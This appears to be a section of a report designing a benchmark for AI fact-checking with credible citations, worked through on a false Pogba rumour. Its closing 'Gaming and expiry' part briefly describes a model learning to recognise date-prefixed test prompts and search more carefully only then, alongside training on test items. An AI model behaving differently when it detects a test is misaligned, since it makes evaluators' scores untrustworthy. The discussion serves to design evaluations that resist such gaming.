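### What to record for each answer

The organisers should store separate results, because they can't break a single score into its parts later. Each answer gets one record for the verdict and one for whether it corrected a false premise. Each citation gets a record for support, role and credibility. Uncited statements stay in the file, marked as uncited, so that a model can't improve its score by deleting links.

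Graders check each citation separately, judging whether the full text of the saved page supports the claim. If nobody can open the page, they mark the citation "unverified", as in EverydayBench, rather than "unsupported".

The last record shows whether the answer expresses doubt, omits doubt that the evidence calls for, adds needless doubt when the evidence is clear, or rightly has none ("none needed"). Recording needless doubt makes it possible to detect a model that attaches "this could not be confirmed" to everything. No study described so far scores both missing and needless doubt alongside citations.

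A language model can fill in most of the records if people check a sample from every system. Huang and colleagues had two people label 90 pairs of claims and web pages. Their model judge's agreement with these people, measured by a form of Cohen's kappa, was 0.71. The two people agreed with each other at 0.81, which is a realistic ceiling for the judge.

### A complete item

The item below uses the Pogba claim. A careful answer might also mention that, according to 195sports, Macron had called Islam the source of international terrorism, but BOOM found no record of him saying so (*No, Pogba Has Not Quit The French National Team Over Macron's Remarks*).

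| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Paul Pogba has quit the France team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism |
| Topic, language, age | Sport, English, more than a year old |
| First known report | 195sports, 25 October 2020 |
| Question date | 27 October 2020 |
| Reference verdict | False |
| Twin item | Same claim on 25 October 2020: not enough evidence |
| Neutral prompt | "It is 27 October 2020. Did Paul Pogba quit the France team over Macron's comments?" |
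| Believing prompt | "It is 27 October 2020. Why did Paul Pogba quit the France team over Macron's comments?" |
| Deciding evidence | Pogba called the reports "100% unfounded", and his club backed him |
| Related false claim | Macron called Islam the source of international terrorism |
| Blocked in the frozen part | The fact-checks by BOOM, Alt News and the Free Press Journal |
| Source conditions | All four; the more reputable source is right |
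| Known weakness | Models may remember the answer |

The archive would include these pages. Al Arabiya's *Pogba denies UK tabloid report about quitting France team over Macron comments* (2020) is there because it prints The Sun's apology. The ratings are invented to show the format.

| Page | Position on the claim | Basis | Three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Refutes | Quotes Pogba's post | High, high, high |
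| Manchester United | Refutes | His employer | High, high, medium |
| Al Arabiya | Refutes | Quotes Pogba and The Sun | High, medium, medium |
| 195sports | Supports | Cites no statement that anyone has confirmed | Low, unknown, unknown |
| Mehr | Supports | Repeats a report | Low, low, low |

In this hypothetical example, two models receive the believing prompt. In Answer A, the model tells the user that Pogba hasn't quit and explains where the story came from.

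| Statement in answer A (invented) | Page cited | Supported? | Role | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogba has not quit the France team | BBC | Yes | Use | High |
| 195sports reported that he had | 195sports | Yes | Mention | Unknown |
| Mehr carried the story too | Mehr | Yes | Mention | Low |
| The Sun has apologised for publishing it | Manchester United | No | Use | High |

Answer B accepts the premise.

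| Statement in answer B (invented) | Page cited | Supported? | Role | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogba quit the France team after Macron's comments | Mehr | Yes | Use | Low |
| 195sports also reported his retirement | 195sports | Yes | Use | Unknown |
| He had won 72 caps for France | BBC | Yes | Use | High |

The full records are as follows.

| Record | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
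| Verdict | Right | Wrong |
| False premise | Corrected | Accepted |
| Citations that support their statement | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Statements with support from a credible page | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Credibility of the page behind the verdict | High | Low |
| Low-credibility pages used as evidence | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt | None needed | Left out |

Answer B scores higher on groundedness and citation accuracy (both 100% against 75%), and even on credible groundedness (33% against 25%). Its only credible citation, a BBC page, supports the number of caps, which is irrelevant to whether Pogba quit. The same page also reports Pogba's denial, which is evidence against the model's verdict, but the answer doesn't mention it.

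Excluding reported claims, as Vykopal and colleagues do, would help only partly. Each answer would have two statements left and score 50% for credible groundedness. Non-credible groundedness would be 0% for A and 50% for B, but B would still score higher on overall groundedness.

Answer A's last link is wrong, so a reader who follows it won't find The Sun's apology. The link should have gone to Al Arabiya. The pass criterion determines whether one wrong link on a minor point should fail an otherwise sound fact-check.

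## What counts as a valid pass criterion

A *pass criterion* turns measurements into a judgement that an answer or a system is good enough, which means little unless the intended use is specified. Whether answer A should fail because of its wrong link depends on how the answer will be used. An editor who opens every link before publishing will find the mistake in a minute. A reader who only wants to know whether Pogba quit is unaffected, because the BBC page proves the verdict. Someone writing about The Sun's apology would have no source for it.

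Many benchmark builders don't explain why their scores support the conclusions people draw from them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty to compare results. These shares are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

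Official guidance also leaves the question open. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Averages and joint conditions

An average score lets a page make up for failing on one quality by doing well on others. Under the weights Jin and colleagues use in SourceBench, a page with the lowest possible score for factual accuracy would still get 77 out of 100 if it matched GPT-5's average cited page on the other seven qualities. That is about one point below the average page from Tavily, the lowest-ranked system. The page's reputable site and named author would also make readers more likely to believe its false claims.

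A *joint rule* instead requires several conditions to hold in the same answer, as the FEVER score did for verdict and evidence. For credibility-aware grounding, an answer could pass if it meets four:

1. The verdict matches the reference verdict for the date of the question.
2. Every *material* statement has a link to at least one credible page that supports it. A statement is material if a reader who learned that it was false would have reason to doubt the verdict.
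3. No statement, however minor, relies only on a poor page.
4. The material statements justify the verdict. Someone who sees only those statements and the cited passages reaches the same conclusion.

A page could count as credible if at least two of its three raters gave it "medium" or "high", and as poor if at least two gave it "low". Conditions 2 and 3 apply only to sources the answer uses, not to those it merely mentions.

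When the evidence doesn't settle the claim, the right verdict is "not enough evidence". The answer then passes if it reports the best evidence on each side, with accurate links, and explains what is missing. An answer that refuses to decide when the evidence is clear fails condition 1.

Answer A passes because the BBC page supports its verdict and what the answer says about Mehr and 195sports is accurate. The bad link for The Sun's apology is still recorded as a fault, but the apology isn't material to whether Pogba quit. Answer B fails because its verdict is wrong and relies on Mehr. If the only test were whether each citation supports its statement, B would have passed and A would have failed.

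The criterion's main weakness is that two graders may disagree about which statements are "material". The organisers should measure how often this happens. If it happens often, they can instead treat every statement as material, which is simpler but would fail answer A.

Joint rules also produce low scores. If a system gets 90% of verdicts right, and each of five material statements independently has a 95% chance of credible support, only about 70% of its answers will meet both conditions. That figure fairly describes what users get, but developers can't tell from it what to fix, so the organisers should also publish the pass rate for each condition.

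### Systems that have to fail

A pass criterion is useless if a system with no fact-checking ability can meet it. In the part of Ge and colleagues' CONFACT dataset where people confirmed the conflict, the answer is "no" for 236 claims and "yes" for 51. A system that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time, more often than every method they tested on those claims except majority voting. But its macro-F1 would be 0.45, lower than that of every method tested.

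Macro-F1 reveals that system's weakness, but it doesn't factor in citations. The table shows how some other simple systems would do on the proposed benchmark, which has 200 true, 200 false and 200 undecidable claims.

| System | Right verdicts | Macro-F1 | Credible groundedness | Pass the joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false", no links | 33% | 0.17 | Nothing to score | 0% |
| Always "not enough evidence", no explanation | 33% | 0.17 | Nothing to score | 0% |
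| Always "false", plus an irrelevant fact from a safe page | 33% | 0.17 | Up to 100% | 0% |
| Right verdict from memory, plus an irrelevant fact from a safe page | 100% | 1.00 | Up to 100% | 0% |

If a benchmark reported verdicts and credible groundedness separately, a system could get top marks on both without giving the reader evidence for its verdicts. For example, it might answer "False. Paul Pogba is a French midfielder", with a link to his club. The verdict is correct and the statement about Pogba is true and well sourced, but that statement doesn't support the verdict.

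These systems fail on condition 4. A bare "False" meets conditions 2 and 3 automatically because it contains no supporting statements. AVeriTeC's third annotator, who judges each claim from the collected evidence alone, applies a test similar to condition 4.

A short answer that cites one reliable page can be a valid pass. For example, "False. Pogba denied the reports", with a link to Reuters, gives the reader a verdict and the evidence for it. Failing such an answer for brevity would encourage padding. However, brevity makes it easier to leave out contrary evidence, and a grader who sees only the cited passages can't tell what is missing. Graders should therefore also compare the answer with the item's list of deciding evidence.

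A system that always answers "not enough evidence" but carefully lists whatever it found on each side could pass on all 200 undecidable claims and fail on the other 400. The pass criterion for a whole system therefore needs a minimum pass rate for each verdict as well as an overall minimum.

### From citations to answers

A failure rate that looks low per citation can be high per answer. If each of n citations fails independently with probability p, the share of answers with at least one failure is:

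1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 90% of ten-citation answers to be clean, only about 1% of citations can fail. With 20 citations, the limit is about 0.5%.

Vykopal and colleagues report a non-credibility rate of only 2.3% for GPT-4o, but it cited about 14 sources per chat, and 14% of its chats included a disinformation site. If each source had an independent 2.3% chance of being non-credible, about 27% of chats would include at least one. The observed share may be lower because non-credible sources tend to appear in the same chats, and the two figures may not count exactly the same sites.

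CiteTrace allows a closer comparison because Seo and colleagues counted failures both ways. The table uses their fidelity failures, where the sentence doesn't properly reflect the page.

| Model | Citations per answer | Citations that fail (%) | Answers with a failure, if independent (%) | Answers with a failure, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3 | 50 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 83 | 62.9 |
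| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 6.8 | 18.0 | 74 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3 | 96 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 9.0 | 42.6 | 99 | 91.8 |

The measured figure is lower for every model, for two likely reasons. First, answers differ in how many citations they contain. If half of Claude Sonnet's answers had five citations and half had about 20, the average would still be 12.7, but independent failures would occur in only 72% of answers, because the short answers would often have none. Second, failures cluster. A question that the search handles badly tends to produce several unsupported sentences at once, while an easy one produces none. The published averages can't separate the two effects.

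The formula is therefore a cautious guide when only a citation rate is available. An evaluator who has the answers themselves should count how many contain a failure.

Counting the answers that contain at least one failure rewards citing less. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet fail on nearly the same share of citations, but far more of Sonnet's answers contain a failure, largely because it cites more than twice as many pages. When Seo and colleagues also counted unsuitable sources and pages whose purpose didn't fit the question, the share of answers with at least one failure ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for Grok with reasoning. Requiring every citation to pass would therefore fail most answers from every model they tested, and removing links would be the easiest way to improve the score.

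Under the joint rule, a faulty link on a minor point usually doesn't fail the answer. But the rule can be too lenient, because a model could attach five links to each material statement and pass even if only one of the five supports it. Publishing citation accuracy next to the pass rate would expose this.

### How many claims a pass needs

A system must get through about 300 independent claims without a failure to rule out a true failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. A system that fails 1% of the time would have a 5% chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰). If one claim fails, the requirement rises to about 470 claims in total.

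The claims have to be independent, and repeated prompts about one claim are not. Vykopal and colleagues' 600 chats per assistant, for example, covered only 100 claims. Had all 600 been free of failures, treating them as independent would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.5%. If the six answers about each claim always passed or failed together, the limit would be 3%. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same claim, the 600 chats would carry as much information as 171 independent ones:

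600 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 171

Vykopal and colleagues calculate their margins of error with the Agresti–Coull method, which assumes independent trials, so the margins are probably too narrow. Resampling the data many times and measuring how much the result varies would be better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) resamples in units that match the design of the evaluation. Here, each unit would be a claim with all its answers.

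*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a particular set of claims, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on claims of that kind. It estimates the difficulty of each item and how much each factor contributes to the variation in scores. Anyone who relies on a pass is predicting performance on claims that weren't in the test, so generalised accuracy is the relevant measure, and its margin of error is wider.

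If a model answers each of 600 claims once, about 552 answers (92%) would have to pass for evaluators to be 95% confident that its true pass rate is at least 90%. For a single verdict with 200 answers, about 169 would have to pass to show a rate of at least 80%. These figures assume the grading contains no errors.

### Correcting for the judge

When a language model grades answers, its mistakes affect the pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for these mistakes with a formula from 1978. The formula uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good answers it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad answers it fails. People estimate both by grading a sample of the same answers.

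True pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of system A's answers. Measured against human grades, the judge passes 98% of good answers but catches only 70% of bad ones. The corrected pass rate is (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.70 − 1), or 88.2%, so system A probably falls short of the 90% it seemed to reach.

The correction adds uncertainty. With 600 test answers and a human-graded sample of 100 good and 100 bad answers, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 95%. More than half of the variance comes from estimating sensitivity, so grading more good answers would narrow the interval fastest. They suggest grading about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining grading between them.

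Each system needs its own sample. In the next example, the judge is better at spotting system B's bad answers than system A's, perhaps because A writes more fluently.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 90% | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 97% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 88.2% | 85.3% |

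B is the better system, but using A's error rates for both puts it three points behind A. Fiedler found such a reversal in real data when comparing two small models on exam questions. On the biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and only 1.09 for the other's, where 1 is no better than chance. When the sum is that close to 1, the formula divides by a number near zero and the result becomes very unstable. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution in such cases, whatever the formula.

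For the joint rule, people should grade the final pass-or-fail result. Correcting each condition separately and multiplying the results would ignore that mistakes on different conditions often occur in the same answer.

Most judges can't measure very low failure rates accurately. If 1% of a system's citations really fail, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 5% of the good ones, the measured failure rate will be almost 6%. To correct this, people would have to review every citation that the judge fails and a sample of those it passes.

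### Where to set the mark

Human fact-checkers are the obvious standard, and a fair comparison needs a second team that checks the same claims without seeing the reference verdicts, because the professionals who produced those verdicts would get a perfect score by definition. The quality of the labels also limits how high the pass mark can be. In CommunityFact, annotators disagreed with about one label in ten, and with labels like that, a pass mark of 95% would partly test whether a system repeats the benchmark's mistakes. Untrained people are a much lower standard, as CONFACT's annotators showed when they rated sources.

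Ordinary search is a more practical standard because many people would use it instead. Google's top five results ranked seventh of 12 in SourceBench and were slightly more relevant to the question than the pages GPT-5 cited. But page scores don't show what people conclude from reading the pages. To set a standard based on search, the organisers would have to recruit people to check the same claims with a search engine, then grade their conclusions and evidence by the same rule they use for the models.

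Doing better than search may still not be enough, because both the chatbot and search may do badly on a new rumour. A chatbot's errors may also be more uniform, since people who search will open different pages and make different mistakes, while a chatbot could give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

A third approach starts from the harm that a bad answer does. A reader who wants to save time can sensibly skip the links if the failure rate is below this level:

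Break-even failure rate = cost of checking ÷ cost of a bad answer

If checking takes five minutes and a bad answer would be as harmful as losing 50 minutes, the break-even error rate is 10%. If a bad answer would be as harmful as losing two working weeks, the rate is about 0.1%. The formula assumes that checking catches the mistake, and it leaves out harm to other people if the reader passes the answer on. The inputs are also guesses. Even so, the gap between the two rates shows why a single pass mark can't suit both football gossip and drug doses.

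A reasonable scheme would have a different mark for each use.

| What a pass would allow | Requirement | Can 600 claims show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A professional uses the answer as a draft and opens every link | More answers pass than when people use ordinary search | Yes, unless the difference is small |
| A reader relies on it for everyday matters without opening links | At least 90% of answers pass, and at least 80% for each verdict | Yes |
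| A reader relies on it for medicine, law or money without opening links | No more than 0.1% of answers fail | No, it would take about 3,000 claims without a failure |

The 90% in the middle row follows from the 50-minute example, so someone who thinks a typical bad answer does more harm than that should set it higher. Nobody has measured what share of any current system's answers would pass the joint rule. The table implies that for medicine, law and money, a benchmark of this size can't justify telling readers to skip checking the links, however well a system scores.

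Pass rates also depend heavily on the cut-off graders set for each condition. Seo and colleagues varied the cut-offs for their three scores one at a time, moving each by one point. The share of citations that failed on all three scores ranged from 0.10% to 1.88%, depending on which cut-off they moved and in which direction. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same in four of the six variations. The organisers should therefore fix and publish the cut-offs before they see any results.

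### Reporting a profile instead

Some evaluators prefer to publish a set of scores without a pass mark. Bean and colleagues advise measuring the parts of a complex ability separately. In NIST's ARIA programme, evaluators get results as a tree and can examine particular parts, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The agency's draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 has organisations build assessments around their own aims. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

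The trade-off in CiteTrace shows why this approach is appealing. An editor who reads every source might prefer GPT-5 to Claude Haiku, because a misreported official document is still a better lead than an accurately reported blog, while a reader who never opens them might prefer neither. A single pass mark would hide the difference, and would make a system just below it look much worse than one just above.

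If a benchmark publishes only a profile of separate scores, someone still has to decide whether to use the system. Without an agreed rule, a company can wait for the results and advertise whichever score makes its product look best. A buyer may average the scores, which again lets a page's good layout offset its inaccuracy.

Users also need to know how often an answer meets all the criteria at once, which a profile of separate averages doesn't show. Suppose a system has the right verdict in 90% of answers and credible support in 90%. If the failures all fall in the same answers, 90% of answers have both, but if the failures never overlap, only 80% do. The averages are the same in either case, so a profile should at least include the joint pass rate. It can then add pass marks for particular uses, and readers who prefer to judge for themselves will still have the same information.

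### Gaming and expiry

A published mark gives developers a reason to optimise for the test. The crudest way is to train on its questions, which the private half of the frozen claims should prevent. NIST launched an evaluation programme in July 2026 that withholds all its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Private items don't stop a slower kind of overfitting that Bean and colleagues describe, in which developers acting in good faith keep whichever methods raise the score.

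A model could also learn to recognise the test, because the frozen prompts begin with a date, such as "It is 27 October 2020", and few real users write like that. A developer could train a model to search more carefully when a prompt opens this way. For the newest claims, the question date is the day of the test, so the organisers can leave the date out of half the prompts and see whether the scores fall.

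Repeated attempts are harder to notice. A system whose true pass rate is exactly 90% has about a 5% chance of getting 552 or more passes. If its developer tries 20 times with fresh claims and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to 64%. The organisers should limit the number of attempts and publish all of them.

Even an honest pass applies only to the model, search tool, and instructions tested, and to whichever interface was used, the public website or the developer interface. Changing any of these should invalidate the pass, because a newer model may do worse, as GPT-5.1 did on FACTS Grounding. A pass can also go out of date because the web changes. In CiteTrace's 15-day collection period, the fidelity failure rate was 34.1% in the first eight days and 30.0% in the last seven, although the two parts may have contained different mixtures of models and questions.

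Companies don't always announce changes to their systems, so testing has to continue. NIST researchers wrote in March 2026 of a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings. Testing systems on the 150 new claims each quarter could detect large changes. If a system's pass rate fell from 92% to 85%, a quarterly test would detect the drop almost nine times out of ten. It would detect a fall to 90% only about a quarter of the time, so a pass should also expire after a year, even if no quarterly test has found a problem.
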